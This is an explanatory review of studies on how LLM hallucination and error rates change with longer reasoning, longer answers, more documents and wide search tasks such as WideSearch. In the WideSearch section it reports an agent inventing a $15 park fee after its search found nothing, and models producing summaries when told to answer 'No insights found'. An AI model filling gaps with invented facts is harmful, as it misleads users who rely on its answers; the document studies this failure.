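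Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* They argue that whether reasoning models hallucinate more depends on their post-training, the training that follows pretraining. One stage of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples of long reasoning. Another is reinforcement learning, which here rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics. Developers may use one or both.

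| Post-training | Reasoning models | Change in accuracy on SimpleQA | Change in accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 points | +2.2 to +4.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 points | −29.9 to −5.6 points |
| Fine-tuning only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 points | −16.0 to +1.7 points |

The first group includes DeepSeek-R1, which scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. In the other two groups, Yao and colleagues often found models repeating the same flawed idea in different words. Models that had only reinforcement learning also gave final answers that did not match their reasoning. In both groups, the probability a model gave to an answer became a worse guide to whether the answer was correct.

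The comparison is uneven. The two Qwen3-32B entries are one model with thinking switched on and off, so the difference between them shows the effect of the thinking mode, not of a training pipeline. Several other comparisons use a base model, and one uses an instruction-tuned model because the developer had not released the base version.

A bigger problem is that the study measures accuracy, not hallucination. A model that starts abstaining instead of guessing loses accuracy but hallucinates less. This happened with Qwen3-8B in the SimpleQA test by Zhao and colleagues, where thinking reduced its accuracy by half a point and its wrong answers by 47 points. The drops in accuracy that Yao and colleagues report may well consist mostly of wrong answers, but accuracy alone cannot show this.

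Later surveys disagree about the full pipeline. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the result with Li and Ng's finding that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after fine-tuning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) says Yao and colleagues consistently found more hallucination in reasoning models, which leaves out the four models that improved.

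Two benchmarks from 2026 distinguish the effect of using a reasoning model from the effect of longer reasoning. On *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to questions about things that do not exist, reasoning models hallucinated more than non-reasoning ones, but a larger thinking budget did not increase the rate. gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low effort, the reverse of its result on SimpleQA. But at medium and high effort its reasoning often ran past the token limit, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

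*HalluWorld* (2026) tests newer models by checking their statements against a simulated grid world, so its rates are not comparable with those on PersonQA. GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 4.8% of questions both without reasoning and at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 7.2% without thinking and 8.1% at the maximum thinking budget. Most of the increase came from questions about causes, where the rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. Overall, more thinking made little difference in this setting, where the models did not need to recall obscure facts.

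### More steps that depend on one another

The second kind of lengthening tests the formula (1 − p)^d directly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start by rearranging it. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability q = 1 − p, the number of steps at which its chance of a perfect run falls to s is

H = ln s / ln q

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693. An improvement that looks negligible on a short test can therefore multiply the length of task a model can handle.

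To test whether q is constant, the researchers designed a task that requires no outside knowledge and no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers count a turn as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, which separates new errors from inherited ones.

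With thinking off, all but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for Qwen3-32B, the best of them, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69. Instead, accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

Sinha and colleagues considered two reasons why accuracy might fall over a long conversation: the growing text might make each turn harder, or the model's own errors might make further errors more likely. To separate them, they replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of these wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models did worse than at the start, so length alone had an effect. The models also did worse the more errors the history contained, an effect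 the researchers call self-conditioning.

Larger models overcame the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with thinking off, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but were less accurate when it contained errors. A plausible reason is that language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so a text full of mistakes makes another mistake likely.

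With thinking on, self-conditioning disappeared in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains a model toward correct results instead of likely continuations, or that the models work out each turn separately because their earlier thinking is no longer in the context. Hiding older turns also helped a model without thinking, which supports the second idea. Asking models to recheck their previous total helped much less, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

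The researchers then gave the models many words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without thinking or written working, none of the models they tested managed more than six. With thinking, the differences were large:

| Model | Steps in one turn | Constant error rate per step that would give this result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 1 in 10,000 |
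| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | about 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 1 in 540 |

The result for GPT-5 is impressive but weaker evidence about depth than it appears, because looking up one word does not depend on looking up another, and the numbers can be added in any order. The list therefore resembles a broad task with 2,176 easy items whose results the model combines into one answer. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in theory do the additions in parallel, so they repeated the test with products of two-by-two matrices, where the order matters. Without thinking, the models could not multiply even two matrices, and as before, thinking brought a large improvement. The turn-by-turn version of the addition task does test depth, because the words arrive one at a time and the model has to carry the total forward.

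### Longer chains in newer experiments

*LEAD* (2026), which also gives models the solution strategy in the prompt, reports that errors in long puzzles are concentrated on a few hard steps. An average error rate per step can therefore be a poor summary. A chain of 100 steps with a 1% error rate at each succeeds 37% of the time. A chain with the same average, in which two steps each fail half the time and the other 98 never fail, succeeds only 25% of the time. The second chain is also easier to repair, because someone who knows where the hard steps are can check only those two.

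*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) tests a much longer chain and argues that compounding errors do not make such chains infeasible. A model runs MD5, an algorithm that turns any data into a short fingerprint, through 196 dependent tool calls. A 50% chance of completing all 196 steps requires about 99.65% accuracy per step. The researchers made the arithmetic reliable by having the model repeat the basic operations and compare the results, so the outcome reflects this checking procedure as well as the model.

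Whether the model writes down its place in the sequence also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that the models in the MD5 experiment sometimes lost track of the round when its number was only implicit. In the paper's own experiments, which measure the chance of failure at each of many trivial steps, the models wrote out a counter, and it stayed correct.

Current models still do worse on longer tasks when the individual steps are hard. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event causes the next. In one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code scored about a fifth as high at 13 stages as they did on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra held up much better in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness, so the drop depends at least partly on the harness. The benchmark uses different tasks at different lengths,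 and it does not establish whether the error rate rose in later stages or the errors simply compounded.

### How false claims survive reflection

In the addition task, a model that thinks can ignore an earlier wrong total because it has the dictionary and can redo the sum. A false belief about a fact is harder to correct. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined this with 1,515 questions about the technical documents that define internet protocols. These documents have a clear scope, and a checker can look up whether a claim about them is true. Some questions were sound, and others contained about three planted errors each.

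The researchers split the reasoning into claims and compared chains that ended in a hallucination with chains that ended in a correct answer:

| Average per chain | Correct answer | Hallucination, sound question | Hallucination, planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 36.8 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| False claims | 0.25 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Explicit reflections | 4.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Hesitations such as "but wait" | 12.7 | 27.9 | 15.8 |

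Reflection was thus more common in the chains that went wrong. Lu and colleagues conclude that it amplifies hallucination by making the model more confident in false claims. The counts do not prove this, because the researchers chose the chains by how they ended, and a model may reflect more when a question is hard. Reflection was also sometimes useful, since models corrected about 42% of their own false claims on sound questions. The "hallucination passage rates" of 62.54% and 56.08% in the paper's introduction equal the shares of generated examples that the researchers kept for the two hallucination groups, so they are not general error rates.

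The models adopted only 26% of the planted errors and corrected or rejected the rest. But they produced about five false claims of their own per chain, and adopted 56% of those. In some cases, a model identified the error in the question and then invented facts that supported its premise anyway.

An editing experiment by Lu and colleagues gives stronger evidence about how errors persist. They changed a claim in the middle of a hallucinated chain of reasoning and let the model continue. The models accepted 71.83% of the edits, but only 22.5% of edits changed the hallucinated outcome to a correct one. In many of the other cases, the model made new false claims or returned to its old conclusion. Edits near the beginning had more effect than later ones. A correct intermediate step therefore does not guarantee a correct answer. However, Gekhman and colleagues found that inventing facts on the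 way to an answer makes a wrong answer more likely, and that choosing chains without invented facts improved accuracy.

### Calculation and recall

There is good evidence that models are reliable on long chains in formal tasks, provided that the model thinks before answering, the steps are simple and the prompt contains everything it needs. Under those conditions, the best models of 2025 could manage hundreds or thousands of steps, and a mistake in an earlier answer did not necessarily affect later ones. Models that did not think first failed on much shorter chains, and their error rate rose along the way. Harder steps can also reduce the limit to a dozen steps or fewer, even for the models of late 2026.

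For facts, the number of steps is a poor guide to reliability. GPT-5 at low effort answered 64.9% of the multi-hop questions in FRAMES correctly but only 41.4% of the single-fact questions in SimpleQA, probably because SimpleQA asks about more obscure facts, which its creators selected because an earlier model got them wrong. Thinking helped much more on FRAMES, where the model scored only 14.6% with minimal thinking, because it could recall the facts separately and then combine them. Even so, about one in five of the answers it gave was wrong.

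Access to evidence makes recall more like a formal task, because the model can check a step instead of relying on memory. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions about hard-to-find information. With a search tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, almost twenty times as much thinking left accuracy unchanged and increased wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

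## Experiments that widen the answer or the source material

A task can get broader without any searching, as when a user asks for a longer biography, puts five questions in one message, or gives the model ten documents to summarise instead of two. If the error rate then rises, there are three possible explanations. The additional facts may be rarer, as in the earlier illustration with 100 items. The text may be so long that the model handles it less well. Or the number of facts may matter in itself, even when they are all well known and the text is short.

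Most experiments change more than one of these at once:

| Change to the task | Rarity of the facts | Amount of text | Number of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A longer answer about one subject | Probably rises | Rises | Rises |
| The same length, spread over two topics instead of one | Probably falls | Same | About the same |
| More text before a section of fixed length | Same | Rises | Rises |
| The same questions, asked together instead of singly | Same | Rises | Rises |
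| More documents to summarise | Matters little, because the documents contain the facts | Rises | May rise |

If a model does worse when the same questions are asked together than when they are asked one at a time, the rarity of the facts can't be the reason. The amount of text also can't explain any improvement from one topic to two at equal length. But none of these changes adds facts without adding text, so it is hard to separate the effect of more facts from the effect of more text.

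### Longer answers about one subject

In FActScore (2023), Min and colleagues checked the atomic claims in generated biographies against the person's Wikipedia page and found more errors in later text. In LongFact (2024), Wei and colleagues extended the approach to other subjects, using Google Search to check claims, and found that precision fell in longer answers. Neither group tested an explanation for its finding. Three of the researchers who tested longer thinking had already looked for an explanation in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

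Researchers asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people ("Tell me a bio of ...") and for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, which was around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. An automatic checker compared each atomic claim with a Wikipedia page, then searched Google for the claims the page did not support.

In the biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9% between the shortest and longest answers. The error rate per claim in biographies therefore rose from 5.5% to 9.5%. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography contains eight to nine times as many errors as a 100-word one. Most of that increase comes from the fivefold rise in claims, and the rest comes from the higher error rate.

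More than half of the drop in precision occurs between 100 and 200 words. If a longer biography repeats the shorter one and then adds to it, the error rate would be about 10% in the second hundred words and about 11% in the remaining three hundred. GPT-4o would then be most reliable on the opening facts, with a roughly constant error rate after them. Precision by sentence fits this pattern, at 97.1% for the first sentence, 92.0% for the second, and 90.8% for all sentences after the first.

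The checker agreed with human annotators on 89% of a sample of 786 claims, compared with 70% for FActScore. The remaining 11% disagreement is still larger than the whole effect of length. This doesn't matter if the checker makes the same mistakes at every length. However, if it more often fails to find support for true but obscure facts, part of the drop comes from the checker.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether precision falls because of the amount of text already written. They had GPT-4o write a section on a person's early life or personal life, followed by a 200-word section on the person's career, and checked only the career section. Adding several hundred words of text and facts to the first section had almost no effect on precision in the career section. Precision went from 92.50% to 92.26% as the early-life section grew from 100 to about 400 words, and rose slightly as the personal-life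 section grew.

To test whether the model was running out of facts it could state reliably, the researchers compared 400 words on a single topic with 200 words on each of two. They pooled the claims so that both conditions covered the same two topics equally. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% when each topic had its own answer and 88.3% when one answer covered both. The other pairs of topics showed similar gains, and the largest was 2.9 points. The answers were the same length in both conditions, so the natural explanation is that filling 400 words on someone's early life forces the model to include details it is less likely to get right.

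One of the paper's examples suggests that this explanation is incomplete. GPT-4o's 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly dates his appointment as chief justice to 2009, but its 100-word version correctly gives February 2010. The model therefore had not run out of knowledge about the appointment.

Experiments on models that describe images offer similar evidence. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) cropped images to about a third of their area, or put two sentences of description in the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier in the answer. If length alone caused hallucinations, their position should have stayed about the same. Plausibly, both changes leave the model with less it can safely describe, so it runs out sooner.

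### Length in newer models

Studies of other models mostly observe answer length instead of setting it. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated answers tend to be longer, and that length alone often detects them as well as more sophisticated methods do. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026), which gives models misinformation to correct in high-risk fields, found that answers under 200 characters were less accurate than answers of 400 to 800. Within a model family, larger models tended to be briefer and more accurate. These results don't show what happens when the same model has to write more about the same thing, because a hard question can make an answer both long and wrong.

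*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) varied the instructions to produce concise or verbose answers, and used GPT-5.1 to judge whether retrieved text supported them. Concise answers scored higher, but after a statistical adjustment for length the order reversed, with 0.824 for verbose answers and 0.714 for concise ones. The paper attributes the original advantage to the smaller number of claims in a short answer. That would explain fewer errors in total, but not a larger share of supported claims. The adjustment is also hard to interpret because the instructions determine much of the length. The experiment included only 50 answers of each kind.

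### Whether one wrong fact leads to another

Long answers could also get worse because early mistakes cause later ones, as happened in the running-total experiments. Zhao and colleagues found little sign of this in biographies. A wrong claim was slightly more likely right after another wrong claim, with a correlation of about 0.1, but they detected no link between claims further apart. They also planted errors in the first sentence, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and let GPT-4o continue. Precision in the rest of the biography was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence. This is a weak test, though, because little else in a biography depends on the exact date of birth.

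Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, put 200 SimpleQA questions to GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B. They kept 111 answers in which the model stated a wrong fact and then made at least one further claim that built on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Replacing it with a different wrong fact reduced the share by about as much.

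When asked each of the 111 questions again on its own, the models answered only 2 correctly, so they were not suppressing something they knew in order to stay consistent. The median length of the continuations stayed at 28 or 29 words, so a change in length does not explain why the new ones contained fewer errors. Selection probably explains part of the improvement. The researchers had picked the original answers because errors followed the first mistake, so almost any fresh continuation would contain fewer. Sadi and colleagues similarly allow that some of the later claims may have been independent fabrications that a new opening happened to make less likely.

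Even with the correct fact in place, nearly half of the answers went wrong later, presumably because the models knew just as little about the surrounding details. Errors in a list of papers would therefore probably cluster within rows, because a model that has invented a title also has to invent the authors and findings, but the next row doesn't depend on them.

### The same questions, singly and together

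The most direct way to test breadth is to ask for the same facts separately and together. Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) did this in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, using 600 Wikipedia topics, half from the most viewed pages and half from the least viewed. For each topic, they had a model write five short questions and one long question that asked for all five facts, and they checked the questions by hand. They tested 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, all closed-book.

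All but the two smallest models were more accurate when they answered the questions one at a time, and those two did badly either way. Almost every model got between 22% and 27% of the facts right in one form and wrong in the other, mostly right alone and wrong in the group. The net loss from grouping must be smaller than this share, because some facts were wrong alone and right in the group.

Rarity cannot explain this loss, since the facts are identical. A model can fail to state something in a longer answer that it states correctly when asked directly, as GPT-4o did with the judge's appointment. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the additional text from that of the additional requests.

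Within the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth, or about 5 points per position. Ul Islam and colleagues suggest that each additional request adds to the load on the model. However, the questions differ by position, and the first ones may be easier. A question writer that starts from the top of a Wikipedia article may well ask about the best-known facts first. Most of the models scored between 30% and 50% on the short questions, so the 51.3% for first facts in the long answers is higher than a typical score on single questions. Shuffling the five requests, as in the test for rarer items described earlier, would distinguish between the two explanations.

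The study also reports "momentum". After four correct facts in a row, the next one was correct 57% of the time, but after three wrong ones, only 24% of the time. Ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as successes and errors reinforcing themselves. But the mixture of popular and obscure topics would produce the same pattern even if no answer affected the next. Suppose a model gets 60% of facts right on popular topics and 20% on obscure ones, regardless of its earlier answers. After four correct facts in a row, the topic would nearly always be popular, so the next fact would be correct about 60% of the time. After three wrong ones, the topic would probably be obscure, and the next fact would be correct 24% of the time.

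### How much rarity matters

Rare facts can be much harder for a model even when it has to state only one. Sadi and colleagues tested two small base models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, on single questions from SimpleQA, which favours obscure facts, and on single questions about well-known facts such as national capitals, currencies and chemical symbols.

| Model | SimpleQA questions answered correctly | Well-known facts answered correctly |
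|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 3 of 200 | 95 of 111 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 3 of 200 | 103 of 111 |

The two sets differ in more than rarity, since SimpleQA questions are often harder to understand as well. In a separate evaluation by the same group, five open models gave wrong answers to 65.5% of questions from niche domains and 43.3% of general ones. This gap is smaller than the first, but both are much wider than the 4-point rise in error rate for longer biographies. Differences as large as those assumed in the earlier 100-item illustration are therefore plausible.

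Who chooses the facts matters too. Besides their short questions, Bang and colleagues gave the same 13 models requests for long answers, such as a description of a cyclone's effects on the island of Réunion. One might expect the long answers to be less reliable, but for ten of the 13 models they contained a smaller share of errors:

| Model | Wrong, as a share of short answers given | Wrong, as a share of claims in long answers |
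|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% | 29% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 51% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 27% | 43% |

In a short question the examiner picks the fact, whereas in a long answer the model can mostly pick facts it knows. Because the two tests use different questions, the table does not show that long answers are safer, only that comparing a short-answer benchmark with a long-answer one is a poor way to measure the effect of length. A request for forty specific papers would leave the model much less choice.

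### Questions with many correct answers

Biographies leave the number of facts open, while a list question has a set of correct answers that the model can fail to complete. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) offers a way of scoring such questions when models answer them closed-book. An answer counts as complete if it contains every verified item and nothing false, and as partial if it contains some of the items and nothing false. Everything else is a failure. With C and P for the shares of complete and partial answers, the completeness score is

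K = C/(C + P)

The score covers only answers without a false item, so it separates omissions from errors. The failure category is cruder because one wrong item fails the whole answer, as under WideSearch's all-or-nothing rule.

*MoNaCo* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,315 realistic questions that take a long time to answer. One is which Nobel Prize category has had the fewest Asian-born recipients. The answer is a single category, but finding it requires the birthplaces of hundreds of people, spread over 871 Wikipedia pages. A typical question requires 12 pages and 53 intermediate answers. Of the 15 models tested, OpenAI's o3 did best, with an F1 of 61.2% and a perfect score on 38.7% of the questions. All the models had low recall, and they tended to hallucinate when an answer combined many facts.

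In another version of the test, Wolfson and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B all the evidence they needed, and the two models still reached an F1 of only 59%. Missing knowledge can't explain the remaining errors. But the evidence was often long, and the average question takes about five reasoning steps, so the result doesn't show that the number of facts caused them. When a simple keyword search picked the documents instead, the models scored more than 12 points lower than when they answered from memory, which suggests that irrelevant material can be worse than none.

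### More documents to summarise

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, varied the number of sources directly. They gave five models sets of 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 documents of about 750 words each, either news articles or conversations, and asked them to list in bullet points all the information on a given subtopic. The documents' creators had written them around known pieces of information, so another model could compare each bullet point with a reference list.

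The share of bullet points that matched nothing in the reference list was between 20% and 45% for news and between 52% and 75% for conversations. This share hardly depended on the number of documents, changing between 2 and 10 documents by at most 5 percentage points for most models and by up to 10 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Recall, however, fell clearly as the number of documents grew. The models were not given a number of points to list, and Belem and colleagues link the drop to lists that did not grow in proportion to the amount of relevant information. Additional documents thus mainly increased omissions rather than the error rate per item.

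Most of the unmatched points were not false, though the paper calls them all hallucinations. Two of the researchers manually examined the errors in summaries of two documents. The results for news are below. The percentages in each row add up to more than 100% because one error can belong to several categories.

| Model | Errors examined | Too generic or uninformative | Off topic or repeated | Misstates a detail | Fabricated |
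|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31 | 52% | 39% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 55 | 62% | 53% | 22% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47 | 79% | 23% | 11% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | 60% | 72% | 16% | 4% |
| Qwen2 72B | 60 | 53% | 87% | 36% | 3% |

If about a fifth of the errors misstate the source, a reported rate of 30% corresponds to a hallucination rate of around 6%. The rates for conversations also shift by about 30% depending on whether a bullet point that partly matches the reference counts as correct, compared with less than 5% for news.

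When Belem and colleagues asked models only for information that appeared in at least two documents, the share of unmatched points rose by 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. The summaries also got shorter, so the amount of text can't explain the increase. Most of the errors in the news summaries came from points that only one document contained. Comparing documents therefore seems to be harder for models than collecting points from each.

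Adding documents did make errors more common in most models when none of the documents covered the subtopic. The prompt told the models to reply "No insights found" in such cases, but GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a summary anyway up to 79% of the time and GPT-4o up to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B's error rate changed little as the number of documents grew. A likely reason for the increase in the other models is that a larger set of documents on a related theme contains more text that looks relevant.

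An added source can also be wrong. Sadi and colleagues planted one false statement in texts of 9 or 31 lines and asked about it. Pythia-2.8B repeated the falsehood 99.7% of the time with the short texts and 95.5% with the long ones. It usually did so even when it had answered correctly without a text. The worked examples in the prompt included instructions to answer only from the text, so repeating the statement was arguably correct. Still, a system that follows its sources this closely will reproduce their errors, and a broad task brings in more sources that could be wrong.

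### Errors near the end of a summary

The error rate barely changed with the number of documents, but it varied within the summaries. In GPT-4o's summaries of ten documents, accuracy rose over the first three bullet points and then fell. The opening points were often broad introductory remarks. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash also tended to end with one or two general "takeaways", which account for some of the errors at the end.

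Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, studied the same question in summaries of single documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They split each summary into claims and used a language-inference model to score how well the source supports each claim, from 0 to 1. In Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries of 1,000-token documents, the average score fell from 0.77 in the first fifth of the summary to 0.69 in the last fifth. For 8,000-token documents, it fell from 0.76 to 0.61. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini showed a similar decline, but Mistral-7B usually did not.

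The decline at the end didn't make long summaries worse overall. Each summary could be up to 30% as long as its source, so summaries and sources could both grow about eightfold over the range of the experiment. A separate check of whole summaries by Llama 3.1 8B found 83.3% of the content faithful for the shortest sources and 86.8% for the longest, with no clear trend in between.

Rare facts can't explain the decline, because the source contains everything the summary needs. Yang and colleagues used news articles to test whether the decline occurs because summaries naturally end with minor or vague points. The scores of human-written summaries dipped in the middle but recovered towards the end, while Llama's kept falling. They suggest that a model attends more to its own text and less to the source as it writes. Llama's attention shifted this way and Mistral's did not, which is consistent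 with their explanation, but two models are weak evidence for a general one.

Dividing the work reduced the decline. When Llama 3.1 8B summarised a 7,000-token document in separate chunks and then merged the results, the score for the last fifth of the summary rose from 0.64 to 0.75, and its gap to the rest shrank from 10 points to 2. This is the best evidence from these experiments that length can lower reliability even when the model is given all the facts. However, the scoring method compares each claim with one part of the source at a time, so a closing sentence that correctly combines several parts can get a low score. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from endings that drew on fewer parts of the document.

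## Benchmarks for search agents: one hidden answer against a full table

A search agent is a language model that sends queries to a search engine, opens web pages and decides from the results what to look up next. Researchers often test such agents on depth with BrowseComp (2025), by Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, which contains 1,266 questions, each with one short but well-hidden answer. For breadth, they use WideSearch, the table-filling benchmark.

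### Scoring a table of 533 concerts

WideSearch contains 200 tasks based on questions from real users, half in English and half in Chinese. Wong and colleagues discarded tasks that a model could complete from memory, and tasks that a person could finish in under ten minutes or with fewer than ten web pages. In a sample of 100 of the remaining tasks, people needed 2.3 hours and 44 pages on average.

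For the Taylor Swift task, the agent must return a table with the date, name, country, city and venue of all 533 concerts. A program first checks that the answer is a valid table with the right columns, and gives it zero if it isn't. The program then matches each row to the answer key by date and compares the cells. Dates and concert names must match exactly after their format is standardised, but for cities and venues, a language model judges whether two entries mean the same thing. Human experts also marked 200 answers, and the automatic scores agreed with theirs 98% of the time.

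If an agent in WideSearch gives the right city and venue but the wrong date, the row matches nothing in the answer key, and the agent gets no credit for any of the row's five cells. A true row that the user didn't ask for also counts as an error. The share of cells marked wrong is therefore probably higher than the hallucination rate.

The best agents of 2025 got more than half of the cells right but rarely got a whole table right. In the rows marked "team", a main agent divided the task among several other agents.

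| Who filled in the table | Perfect tables | Row F1 | Cell F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, alone | 2.3% | 31.7% | 57.9% |
| OpenAI o3, alone | 4.5% | 34.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, team | 3.6% | 38.5% | 62.2% |
| OpenAI o3, team | 5.1% | 37.8% | 57.3% |
| One person | 20% | 69.2% | 82.4% |

The best success rate was 5.1% in the 2025 version of the paper, but Wong and colleagues report 7% in the version published at a conference in 2026. The human results come from ten people who each did two tasks. They could take as long as they liked and use any tools, including AI assistants, and four of their 20 tables were perfect.

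Repeated attempts improved results much more for individual cells than for whole tables. Wong and colleagues ran Kimi K2 up to 128 times on each task and kept the best result. Cell F1 rose to nearly 80%, but Kimi K2 produced a perfect table even once on fewer than 20% of the tasks. They conclude that individual facts aren't particularly difficult to find, but that it is difficult to find all of them. A user could not expect to reach that 80%, though, because picking the best table requires the answer key.

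### Wrong cells and missing cells

Recall was lower than precision for every system. For the Claude Sonnet 4 team, average precision was 68.6% and average recall 60.5%, and for DeepSeek-R1 working alone, they were 57.3% and 37.2%. From these averages one can estimate what happens to every 100 cells that a task requires:

| Per 100 required cells | Claude Sonnet 4, team | DeepSeek-R1, alone |
|---|---|---|
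| Filled in | 88 | 65 |
| Right | 60 | 37 |
| Wrong | 28 | 28 |
| Missing | 12 to 40 | 35 to 63 |

The number of missing cells is a range because a wrong cell can either replace a required one or belong to a surplus row. Even at the low end of the range, DeepSeek-R1 leaves out more cells than it fills in incorrectly. The Claude team probably does too, but the averages aren't enough to confirm it. Both systems fill in about the same number of wrong cells, so the stronger one does better mainly by supplying cells that the weaker one leaves out.

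One reason for the omissions is that the agents did little searching. Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, averaged eight searches and three or four page visits per task, whereas people consulted 44 pages. Search results include page summaries, so an agent can learn something from a page without opening it, but hardly enough to fill hundreds of cells.

Wong and colleagues describe four failures in detail, all by Gemini 2.5 Pro working alone. Each illustrates a different kind of error:

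| Request | What the agent did | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Top universities in five subjects, with application deadlines and fees | Searched only for the subject rankings | Omission |
| Growth rates for every country in sub-Saharan Africa | Found regional averages, then declined to answer | Abstention |
| Minimum grades for a master's degree at Harvard | Used a figure from the University of Houston | Misattribution |
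| Entrance fee for Everglades National Park in June 2025 | Found nothing and answered $15 | Fabrication |

The agent entered a fee of $15 after its search found nothing, when it could have left the cell as "NA". Wong and colleagues report that models sometimes fall back on what they learned in training when a search returns nothing relevant. The $15 is either a fabrication or an outdated fee that the model saw in training, and it is a hallucination in both cases.

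This failure doesn't depend on the length of the table. The agent might well have given the same answer to a single question about the Everglades. A broad task gives the agent more chances to invent something but doesn't necessarily raise the rate of fabrication. Wong and colleagues don't say how often each kind of failure occurred, so we can't tell from the examples whether fabrication was common.

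### Why the errors are not independent

People completed four out of 20 WideSearch tables without a mistake, which would be almost impossible if errors in different cells were independent. If a person has an 82.4% chance of getting each cell right, taking the human F1 as a rough measure of accuracy, the list formula, (1 − p)^b, gives about a one in 250 million chance of a perfect table with 100 cells. Nearly all WideSearch tables are larger than that.

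The sources disagree on how much larger. Wong and colleagues give an average of 2,001 cells for the Chinese tasks and 939 for the English ones, or about 1,470 overall. *DeepWideSearch*, by Lan and colleagues, gives 451 for the same benchmark, and *Table-as-Search*, a later paper by much the same group (Lan, Henry and colleagues, 2026), gives 275.

All three count cells as rows multiplied by columns, so the disagreement doesn't come from the definition, or from the difference between averages and typical values. Wong and colleagues also report how many tables fall into each size range, and the average would be about 750 cells even if every table had the fewest cells its range allows. The lower figures must therefore describe a different set of tables or a later version of the benchmark, unless the distribution, which Wong and colleagues call "projected", may itself be an estimate. By their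 count, only two of the 200 tables have 100 cells or fewer, and even tables averaging 275 cells would be far too large for four of them to be perfect if errors were independent.

Errors must therefore be concentrated in some tables. Repeated attempts provide a second test that doesn't depend on table size. The o3 team produced a perfect table in 5.1% of its runs. If every task had the same 5.1% chance of success, four attempts would produce at least one perfect table for 19% of the tasks, but they did so for only 9.5%. Kimi K2, working alone, succeeded in 1.1% of its runs. With equal chances, 128 attempts should have produced at least one perfect table for about three quarters of the tasks, but the actual share was below 20%. The successes came mostly from the same few tasks, and most of the other tables were almost never completed perfectly.

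Cell errors may cluster, partly because of how the web is organised. An agent may find one table nearly complete on a single official page but have to assemble another from dozens of sources. Misreading the request can also spoil a whole column, and a wrong date spoils a whole row. If cell errors were independent and a table had five columns, the Claude team's cell F1 of 62.2% would imply that about 9% of rows were right, but its row F1 was 38.5%.

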